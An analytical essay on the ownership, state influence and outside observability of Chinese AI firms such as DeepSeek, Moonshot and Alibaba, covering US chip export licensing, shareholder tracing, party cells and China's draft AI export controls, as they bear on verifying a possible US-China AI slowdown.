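# What Outsiders Can See of Chinese AI Companies, and Whether to Treat Them as State Programs

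## The firms, and what makes an AI developer visible

China's best-known AI developers are companies with founders, outside investors, paying customers and products that anyone can try. They also operate under the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it controls, and several have shareholders that invest public money. A firm that mixes private control, state capital and party influence is a hybrid firm. Outsiders can see such a firm as a business subject to government intrusion or as a government effort that includes a business.

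Which reading is right matters most for observability, meaning how much outsiders can learn about an AI developer's computing power, projects and intentions, and how reliably. Outsiders could learn very little about a secret government laboratory, but they can learn a good deal about a company listed on a foreign stock exchange. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba fall between the two, though not all at the same point.

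### The companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, out of High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he already ran. The company became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers and came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cited one person who knew the deal as saying that this first round raised around 50 billion yuan and that the company was worth about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion) after it. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of the round.

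Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI in Beijing, also in 2023. Its chatbot and models are both called Kimi. Jiang put Moonshot's June 2026 valuation at US$30 billion. Both companies were still private in August 2026 and were reportedly preparing stock-market listings, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study that traces Chinese AI companies' owners through corporate filings.

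Alibaba is much older and larger. Jack Ma and a group of colleagues started it in Hangzhou in 1999 as an online marketplace, and it now runs one of China's biggest cloud-computing businesses. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and its AI models are called Qwen. WireScreen found that Alibaba had also invested in three of the five leading AI start-ups, which compete with it.

Those five are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 by people from Tsinghua), MiniMax (Shanghai, 2021) and StepFun (Shanghai, 2023). Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026, and by June Zhipu's market value was US$95 billion, well above DeepSeek's. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, also builds models and invested in Zhipu before its listing.

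### Why anyone needs to look

Some researchers and officials worry about self-improving AI, meaning systems that research their own successors, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Rivals who thought this too dangerous to rush could agree to slow it down. The United States and China have begun to talk but have made no such agreement. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Donald Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported from the same meeting that chips and export controls remained in dispute.

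A promise to slow down would ask more of both sides than guardrails do. Suppose each government would gain *S* from a joint slowdown, would lose *L* if it slowed while the other raced on, and counts an ordinary race as zero. If it puts the chance that the other side is cheating at *q*, slowing down is worthwhile only when

(1 − *q*)*S* > *qL*, which is the same as *q* < *S*/(*S* + *L*).

If being left behind is nine times as bad as a joint slowdown is good, each government has to be at least 90 per cent confident that the other will slow down too. This model is crude, with only one round and no penalty for cheating, but it shows why trust alone is unlikely to sustain such a deal and why each side would want evidence.

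Evidence of a hidden project has to come early, because a project that speeds up as it goes may be too far ahead to catch by the time anyone finds it. A developer that has slowed down also needs a way to show it, or a nervous rival will start racing again on a false alarm.

### What an observer would want to know

The first item is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Two generations come up often, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100 and the later H200, along with the H800 and H20, which are weaker versions made for the Chinese market. Blackwell is newer and faster, and includes the B200 and B300 as well as the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell chips with a general-purpose processor. Compute is the processing power these chips supply. A developer's compute holdings are all the chips it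 can use, including those it rents or reaches over a network, and they limit everything else it does.

Next come training runs. A training run is the single computation that produces a model, and a common rule of thumb puts its size at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 might sustain 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would finish in about 17 days, and 2,000 of them in about 87. Someone who knows the size of the run therefore still does not know how many chips the developer has. The inference from chips to runs is just as loose, because the same machines can train a new model one month and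 answer customers' questions the next.

Outsiders have a harder time examining models that a developer has built but not released. Chinese firms often publish open weights, meaning that they post a model's parameters for anyone to download. Outsiders can then measure the model's size and test its abilities without asking permission, but only for the models a firm chooses to post. An AI system that speeds up research is useful to its owner even if it never becomes a product, and the other side in a slowdown agreement would be looking for exactly this kind of system.

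Outsiders can hear about a company's aims more easily than they can check them. One of Jiang's sources said that Liang told investors in an online meeting in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent, and had no interest in anything else. The source added that Liang was committed to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human capabilities. If this account is accurate, commercial pressure alone is unlikely to slow DeepSeek down, but the account comes from one person and describes a sales pitch.

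The last item is who can order a halt. It might be the founder, the board, a ministry or a party committee, and this may vary by firm. Governments would sign any slowdown agreement, so the agreement would be only as reliable as each government's power to stop the companies under it. On this one point, tight state control of a firm could reassure a foreign observer.

### Two pure types

How much of this an observer can find out depends on the kind of organisation doing the work. Two extremes are a useful starting point.

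A purely private company, at one end of the range, needs investors, and investors talk. People close to the deal told a newspaper the size of DeepSeek's June round, its valuation and Liang's remarks. A company's customers notice what its products can do, what they cost and when they stop working. Its engineers publish papers, change employers and describe their old jobs on their CVs. Lawsuits can force internal documents into the open. Hardly any of this exists to help a foreign inspector, and a company can keep quiet or mislead, but it would have to do so with many groups of people at once, who have no particular reason to help it.

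A state program is an AI effort that a government funds, directs and can keep secret. Its funding may appear in the budget under a heading that hides its purpose. It can classify its results and bind its staff by secrecy law, and it doesn't need customers or a product. Intelligence services are mainly the ones who watch it, using satellites, intercepted messages and informants. The American atomic bomb project of the 1940s is the usual model, but even its secrecy left public evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this meant the United States was building a bomb.

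Secret AI work would also be hard to monitor. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity and is easy to see in satellite images, but the images don't show what its chips are computing. Intelligence services usually keep what they learn to themselves, so others can't judge how good the evidence was.

Real developers mix the two types. WireScreen traced the share registers of the five start-ups and concluded that "private or state-owned?" was too crude a question to ask of any of them. That finding concerned ownership, and the two types still serve as the ends of a scale for observability. A firm can be near the company end for one item on the list, such as its published models, and much nearer the other end for its chips.

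### American export controls

Some of the best evidence about chips comes from a third source, the export paperwork of the country that sells them. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. As of early December 2026, sellers can still apply to ship the H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it. Applications for the faster Blackwell chips face a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse them by default. Since November the rules have also covered data centres in other countries that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

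US controls on chip exports reached their current form after four years of reversals. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that handles export licences, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia kept designing chips to fit under the limits, first the H800, which had slower links between chips, and then the H20, which had far less arithmetic power. The US government also halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later, a reversal that Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

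The present licensing policy dates from 15 January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. This measure is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, and it also exceeds a second limit, on memory speed.

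The conditions are strict, and several produce information. For any given chip, the maker may ship to China at most half the volume it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give the government a list of remote users in China and several other countries.

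Some of the information the government collected became public in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released details of 21 licence applications. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) summarised them. By 11 May the Bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Alibaba's share was 75,000. Far fewer chips were delivered than approved, because Beijing had its own reasons to hold them back.

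Chinese companies need their government's permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. It also covers Nvidia's halt to shipments, which interim chief executive Colette Kress announced on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Nvidia had sold US$2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October.

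Two days after Kress spoke, the rule on remote access took effect. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around the controls by using chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains how the rule works in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s, which would take seven and a half months to complete the training run in the earlier example. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips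 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

A further measure would extend the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

This licensing paperwork has revealed information about Chinese compute that China did not disclose itself. The public learned of Alibaba's 75,000 approved chips from a committee of the US Congress. If Nvidia's halt lasts, there will be fewer such figures to release, and Chinese firms that buy Chinese-made chips instead will not need to apply for American licences.

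## Who owns the firms and who holds the votes

Founders still control most of China's leading AI start-ups, and public bodies own larger stakes in some of them than their shareholder lists suggest. The evidence for both comes mainly from China's corporate registry, which covers only part of each company.

### Two layers, one of them public

Most of the five leading start-ups began as two companies, an offshore holding company above an operating company in mainland China. The holding company is usually registered in the Cayman Islands and has a Hong Kong company beneath it. Venture funds and founders hold shares in the holding company, which sells shares to the public if the group lists. The operating company employs the staff, holds the licences and earns the revenue.

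Anyone can look up an operating company's shareholders in the Chinese registry. Its offshore parent files nothing in China, and the parent's shareholder list generally stays private until the parent goes public. Government bodies tend to hold their shares in the operating company, so Chinese records usually show state shareholders but often miss foreign venture capital.

StepFun is an extreme case. The latest register that WireScreen holds for its operating company lists the founder, Jiang Daxin, as the holder of 99 per cent of the shares, even though Tencent and several venture firms have invested in StepFun. Presumably they held their shares offshore. In some Chinese groups, one company controls another through contracts rather than ownership, and the controlled company's registered shareholders may have little claim on its profits.

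Some firms are now dismantling this arrangement, which WireScreen attributes to Chinese regulators' pressure on offshore holding structures. StepFun gave up its two-layer structure in April 2026 and became a joint-stock company, the form a mainland company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Moonshot was reportedly considering the same step ahead of a Hong Kong listing. Zhipu listed as a mainland company. MiniMax kept its offshore parent, but that parent trades in Hong Kong, so its main shareholders are still publicly disclosed. Ownership of a single-layer company should be easier for outsiders to trace, since all the owners have to hold their shares in the same company.

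### Look-through ownership

Many shareholders on a Chinese register are funds and partnerships that have their own owners. A look-through calculation traces each one to its final owners and multiplies the stakes at each step.

Here is an invented example. A fund holds 11.8 per cent of an AI firm, and a public body holds 30 per cent of the fund. The public body's look-through stake in the firm is

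0.30 × 0.118 = 0.0354, or 3.54 per cent.

If the same body also holds 10 per cent of a second fund that owns 4 per cent of the firm, its total stake rises by 0.4 points to 3.94 per cent. Longer chains work the same way, by multiplying the stakes along each route and then adding the results.

The look-through figure of 3.54 per cent measures the public body's financial claim. It is wrong as a measure of voting power, because whoever runs a fund votes all of its shares. In the example, the public body controls the votes on all of the first fund's 11.8 per cent if it can tell the manager what to do, and on none of it if a private manager decides independently.

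Chinese listed companies publish such figures themselves when an investment excites their shareholders. After DeepSeek's first funding round, the supplement maker By-Health announced a look-through stake of 0.04 per cent and the luggage maker Korrun announced one of 0.0114 per cent, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The newspaper used stakes like these and the sums paid for them to calculate that DeepSeek was worth between 320 and 350 billion yuan, less than the 400 billion that Jiang's source had given.

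### What WireScreen found

WireScreen, which sells corporate data, traced hidden state shareholders on 6 August 2026. Its figures are worth checking because such findings are good advertising for the company.

| Company | Founders' position | Government bodies | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | 0.28% | Operating company |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1% | Operating company |
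| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Listed company |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares; 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure | Whole listed group |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, 99% | No figure | Operating company, before April 2026 |

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body: Yang, Tencent (through an investment vehicle), a growth fund with 11.8 per cent, a technology fund with 4 per cent, and nine other individuals and partnerships. WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that hold stakes indirectly through these shareholders. The national pension reserve, the National Council for Social Security Fund, has the largest, at 7.4 per cent. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 per cent, the central government's agency for state-owned companies 1.3, the city government of Yangzhou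 1 and Shanghai's state-asset agency 0.8. The other thirteen are provincial, city and district offices with between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent each.

Yang owns 51.8 per cent of Moonshot, and these bodies' 18.1 per cent is more than a third of the rest. Their share is also larger than the combined holdings of the growth fund and the technology fund, so public money must reach Moonshot through at least one other shareholder. WireScreen recorded state enterprises (4.5 per cent), government guidance funds (3.6 per cent) and state-linked insurers (1.8 per cent) separately and excluded them from the total, so a broader definition of the state would give a higher number.

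Moonshot's 18.1 per cent is also the hardest figure to confirm, because WireScreen computed it and it does not appear in any filed document. It covers only the Beijing company, and an unknown part of the group's ownership is held offshore, so the evidence does not support quoting it as the state's share of Moonshot as a whole.

Zhipu's figures are on firmer ground, because WireScreen took them from the company's listing prospectus. MiniMax's come from Hong Kong disclosures and show how far shares and votes can drift apart. Yan's shares carry extra votes. If a founder holds a fraction *s* of the shares and each carries *k* votes, while everyone else's carry one, the founder's share of the votes is

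*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

If 22.7 per cent of the shares carried ten votes each, the usual maximum in Hong Kong, they would account for about 75 per cent of the votes.

The StepFun entry is out of date. Shanghai state investment vehicles, the state insurer China Life, and Pudong Venture Capital joined the company's funding round in January 2026, but WireScreen was still waiting for the rebuilt register that would show their stakes.

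### DeepSeek's first round, June 2026

DeepSeek's entry is the easiest to check because the company changed its registration shortly before WireScreen's tracing and again in November, and Chinese business reporters examined the filings both times.

High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding until June, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Jiang reported that Liang was the largest backer of the round, which there had been speculation the government's semiconductor fund would lead. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested about 1 billion, or 2 per cent of the total.

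The commercial investors invested in DeepSeek through a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless the company listed sooner. The AI fund bought its shares directly and, according to the reported terms, was the only outsider with a vote.

The new shareholders appeared in the registry in July. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) put the AI fund's holding at about 0.28 per cent, the same as WireScreen's figure, and the investors' partnership's at about 8.52 per cent. Those two holdings account for all the registered capital that DeepSeek added at the time, so Liang's reported 20 billion yuan must have come in at another time or without DeepSeek issuing new shares for it.

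One of WireScreen's findings looks doubtful in this light. It attributes 1.7 per cent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1 per cent to Xu Chenye, two founders of Tencent, and describes these as personal stakes in addition to the company's own. But Tencent's vehicles hold a little over a third of the investors' partnership, which comes to about 2.8 per cent of DeepSeek, almost the same as the 2.7 per cent attributed to the two founders. WireScreen more likely traced Tencent's own stake to the people who hold shares in its mainland companies on its behalf. It does warn that such nominee arrangements can separate ownership from control.

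### DeepSeek's second round, October 2026

DeepSeek's second round was twice as large, raising about 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, about 27 per cent of it from state investors. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised in Chinese. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, and the registry does not record how much investors paid. It does record each investor's share of the new investors' partnership, which allows a check.

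杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, listed every partner. Tencent holds 9.5653 per cent of the partnership, and if that stake cost the reported 10 billion yuan, the whole partnership paid about 104.5 billion. The AI fund again invested directly, and its 1 billion yuan brings the total to about 105.5 billion.

The state's share can be calculated in the same way. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold 7.65 per cent of the partnership, a China Life fund 4.78, China Telecom 2.87, two vehicles of the investment bank CICC 1.91 between them, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.60. Together they hold about 26.5 per cent. Adding the AI fund's billion gives 27 per cent of the round, as reported. The figure depends on which investors are counted as the state. It includes CITIC Securities, a listed stockbroker, and excludes any public money inside the private funds.

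By 17 November, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 49.70 per cent of DeepSeek's operating company, Liang held 25.60 per cent directly, the October investors' partnership held 17.27 per cent, the June investors' partnership 7.04 per cent and the AI fund 0.39 per cent, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

Liang's total, direct and indirect, was then about 67.42 per cent, by the estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The article doesn't explain the calculation, but the number fits WireScreen's. The October round raised the registered capital from 16.447 million yuan to 19.919 million, so a holder of 81.6 per cent who bought nothing would have ended up with

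81.6 × 16.447 / 19.919 ≈ 67.4 per cent.

The same arithmetic counts against another figure that circulated in July, the 84.29 per cent in 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), because that stake would have shrunk to 69.6 per cent. The commentary cautioned that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms and that reports disagreed.

With these numbers it is possible to separate three things that headlines about "state money in DeepSeek" run together.

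| State investors' share of | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised in the round | 2% | 27% |
| DeepSeek's equity afterwards | 0.28% | about 5% |
| Votes afterwards, on the reported terms | 0.28% | 0.39% |

The October equity figure, about 5 per cent, is 26.5 per cent of the new partnership's 17.27 per cent stake, plus the AI fund's own 0.39 per cent. It is much smaller than 27 per cent because the round sold only about a sixth of the company.

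The investors' share of the votes is smaller still, because the October investors get none either, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the partnership's shares, and the limited partners receive their part of the profits. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, found that one company is general partner of both investors' partnerships, and that Liang owns 99 per cent of it. The 67.42 per cent estimate also implies that Liang owns about 84 per cent of Ningbo Cheng'en. If he runs that partnership too, he votes 99.6 per cent of DeepSeek's shares while owning about two thirds of them.

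A vote of 0.39 per cent can't decide or block anything on its own. It would matter if it came with special rights, like those of a golden share, a small state stake that carries a board seat or a veto. 虎嗅's commentary describes the AI fund's vote as a channel for computing-power matters. The agreement between the fund and DeepSeek is not public, so the channel could be a real right or a commentator's guess.

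### Alibaba

Alibaba is listed on two stock exchanges, so its ownership is easier to trace. The listed company is the Cayman Islands parent of the mainland businesses, some of which are tied to it by contract. No shareholder has a majority. Each share carries one vote, but a partnership of senior managers can nominate more than half of the directors, which lets management keep control without owning much of the company. State funds can buy Alibaba shares on the market, and outsiders might not notice a small holding.

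Outsiders know less about what Alibaba owns in other AI companies. In August it held 12.6 per cent of MiniMax, making it the largest outside shareholder. Reported figures for its stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36 per cent, and the companies have not confirmed a number to WireScreen or anyone else. Outsiders probably know more about the MiniMax stake because MiniMax's parent is listed and Moonshot's is not.

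### From state money to state control

DeepSeek's October round is poor evidence that a rising state share means rising state control. State investors invested roughly 28 billion yuan on the same terms as everyone else. 杨 reported that at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining this kind of structure. DeepSeek vetted the investors and rejected one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Some investors asked for better terms and were told there was nothing to negotiate. Those who got in received little information about the company, so even a state-owned telephone company with billions of yuan in DeepSeek may know little more about its research than a careful reader of its papers.

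Investors without votes can still have influence. DeepSeek raised money twice in five months and may need more, so its founder, Liang, has reason to keep large investors content. China Mobile and China Telecom could also help it sell to business customers through their cloud services. CITIC Securities is reportedly both investing in DeepSeek and preparing its stock-market listing. These ties give the state companies some leverage over DeepSeek's business, but each company has its own commercial aims, and none of the reported terms lets them order Liang to start or stop a project.

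The public stake in Moonshot is larger, but it is weaker evidence of state control than it looks. The public holders include a pension reserve, a handful of cities and a set of district offices, which do not necessarily vote as a bloc. They hold their stakes through funds, whose managers cast the votes. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes to amend a company's articles, so Yang cannot amend them alone with 51.8 per cent. The eighteen government bodies could not block an amendment on their own either, even if they voted every share that WireScreen attributes to them.

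The state also has power over firms in which it owns no shares. Chinese regulators pressed companies to give up their offshore parents, and StepFun rebuilt its whole corporate structure. The regulators could have done this without owning any shares. MiniMax, for which WireScreen lists no government stake, needs the same permission from Beijing to buy H200s as a company backed by a dozen city governments.

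## How the party-state directs private firms

Owning shares is only one way for the party-state to influence an AI company. Officials can also organise party members among its staff, summon its executives, restrict its models' output, block its sale to foreign buyers and require licences for the technology it exports.

These powers could mean only that officials can intervene when they choose, or that officials routinely decide which models a company trains and how it uses its chips. The difference matters for a slowdown agreement because a government that can only intervene could order a company to stop, but would then have to find out whether the company had obeyed. A government that ran the projects itself would already know, and could more easily hide them from everyone else.

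### Party committees

Most large Chinese companies contain party cells, groups of Communist Party members who organise within the company and answer to the party outside it. The more senior ones are called party committees. Company law has provided for cells since 1993 and required them since 2005, and party initiatives in 2018 and 2020 greatly expanded them, as von Carnap explains in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (2025). They range from shop-floor groups to board-level units, and one company can have hundreds. Cells teach the party's ideology, check that the company follows regulations and watch for disloyalty. In some cases, von Carnap writes, they also bring in state capital or give the party influence over executives' decisions.

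Private companies had 1.6 million party cells in 2023, according to the official count. Von Carnap puts the average share of companies with a cell above 90 per cent across sectors and close to 100 per cent in technology. China has tens of millions of private companies, so the 90 per cent presumably refers to the larger ones. By 2018, Alibaba had 200 cells with more than 7,000 members, or about 35 members each. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, resisted having cells at first but later gave in.

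None of this shows how often a party cell changes what a company does. To find out, a researcher would have to compare similar companies with and without cells, or the same company before and after it set one up. Von Carnap makes no such comparison, and if nearly every technology company has a cell, few companies without one are left to study. The numbers are good evidence that the party has people in place, which gives it standing power over companies, but poor evidence that those people steer research.

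Party cells may matter more as a source of information for Beijing. The seven thousand party members at Alibaba could tell officials a lot about the company's unannounced projects if asked. Foreigners can find out how many cells there are, but not what members discuss at their meetings.

### Golden shares

Between 2021 and 2023, Chinese state bodies bought golden shares in subsidiaries of several internet companies. *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by Sayari, another seller of corporate data, traces these purchases through the corporate registry.

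| Company | Date | What the state bought | The state's director |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | April 2021 | 1% of Beijing Douyin Information Service | Wu Shugang, who had worked for the internet regulator |
| Kuaishou, a video platform | Late 2022 | 1% of Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Shares a name with a former executive at a state broadcaster's subsidiary |
| Alibaba | January 2023 | 1% of Guangzhou Antler Information Technology | Shares a name with a mid-level official at the regulator |
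| Tencent | October 2023 | A stake in Shenzhen Yayue Technology | No name reported |

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, bought three of the four stakes through an investment fund it controls. A Beijing television network bought the Kuaishou stake.

ByteDance's case is the best documented. The subsidiary's charter gives Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the allocation of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. Those rights could easily cover investment in AI, but the state seems to have cared mostly about what ByteDance's users would read and watch. Wu's experience was in monitoring online commentary, and the company's party secretary was also its editor-in-chief.

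According to Sayari, the regulator used the Alibaba stake to tighten control over content at Youku, a video site, and UCWeb, a browser. Sayari does not connect the stake with Qwen or Alibaba's data centres. Kuaishou said in 2022 that its state shareholder had no veto over the business, so state shareholders' rights evidently differ between companies.

Outsiders can see only part of such an arrangement. The registry lists the shareholder and the directors, but it doesn't mark a share as golden. Sayari looks for clues, such as a holding of 1 per cent, a state owner further up the ownership chain and a new director with no history at the company. Some of its identifications rest on a director having the same name as an official, which is weak evidence because many people in China share names. The rights that come with a stake are even harder to discover.

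Neither Sayari nor von Carnap lists a golden share at DeepSeek, Moonshot or the other three leading start-ups, but both studies appeared before the state's AI fund bought its small voting stake in DeepSeek. Even if that stake carries a veto, the power to block decisions does not show that the state directs the company day to day. Records of how state directors voted might show something closer to daily direction, but neither study includes any.

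### Summonses

A regulator can also call executives in for a formal interview and tell them what to correct. Officials held 1,998 of these interviews in the first 500 days after China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, about four a day, and 11,159 in 2024, about 30 a day. Von Carnap, who collected the figures, adds that officials also hold confidential "tea chats", for which there is no public count.

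Thirty interviews a day is a lot of contact, and it is the best available number to support the view that the state manages technology companies closely. But the total covers companies of all kinds, and von Carnap does not say how many of the interviews concerned AI. Regulators also usually hold interviews in response to something a company has already done, which they would need to do less often if they approved every decision beforehand.

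Some of the pressure is public. In 2018, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a letter of self-criticism in which he admitted failures in moderating content and pledged loyalty to socialist values. Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a 2020 speech, then disappeared from public view for three months and kept a low profile for years. State media presented him as a loyal entrepreneur again in early 2025.

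Episodes like these make the absence of recorded orders hard to interpret. A founder who saw what happened to Ma may do what the party wants without being asked. That works best where the party's wishes are obvious, as they are on censorship. It would work less well for a slowdown in AI research, because Beijing has urged companies for years to catch up with the United States. Founders would need a clear instruction to conclude that it now wanted the opposite.

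### Rules on what models may say

China regulates chatbots and similar products mainly through the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator.

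To comply, developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model produces, according to Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026). When outsiders test them, leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or answer with the government's version. Some of this behavior remains when others adapt the models. Wang cites a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Some foreign companies that deployed a DeepSeek model tried to remove its political bias, but not all succeeded.

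The limits officials set on a product's answers are the clearest case of the state changing what AI developers make. They are unusually easy to verify, since anyone can download a model with open weights and test its answers. The limits also apply all the time, without an official having to intervene. But they fall well short of day-to-day direction, because the company still chooses the model's size, design and purpose.

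The measures would be of little help to someone monitoring a slowdown, because they govern services offered to the public. They don't apply to a model that a company trains only for its own researchers.

### Approval of foreign deals

Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users, belonged to the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After a US$75 million investment led by the American venture firm Benchmark in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than US$2 billion.

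The following year, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus on national security grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 11 August, more than three months after the order, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the acquisition. It then resumed operating independently, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

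Beijing reversed the purchase of Manus even though the company had a Singaporean parent and no Chinese offices, and its foreign buyer had already completed the deal. The state's standing power can therefore reach a company that has left China. The same facts are evidence against day-to-day direction, because officials who were closely managing Manus would hardly have let it close its Chinese offices, leave the country and sell itself before they objected.

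Blocking Manus's sale to Meta also affects what outsiders can learn about Manus, because its owner would have been a listed American company subject to US courts and regulators. Other founders who want to sell abroad now have reason to ask Beijing first.

Beijing's permits for Nvidia's H200 chips give officials similar power over a company's growth, though in the reported cases officials set only the number of chips and let the companies decide what to run on them.

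### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. They were part of a list of 40 that also covered biotechnology and solar power. A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the final catalogue has not yet been published.

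The draft treats different ways of going abroad very differently.

| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Banned | Systems that generate and mutate malicious code by themselves; models trained on "core data"; agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Licence required | Models trained on "important data"; very large or highly capable models; agents above a certain performance; AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities; designs for AI chips and for the fast links between them |
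| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; deployment on a company's own cloud abroad; computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| Outside the controls | Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces; small models that run on a user's device; technology already public through open releases or academic papers |

"Core data" and "important data" are China's legal categories for information that bears on national security. A model trained on either would fall under the controls regardless of its size.

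For other models, Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* lists three criteria: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. The article first appeared on Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) named Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

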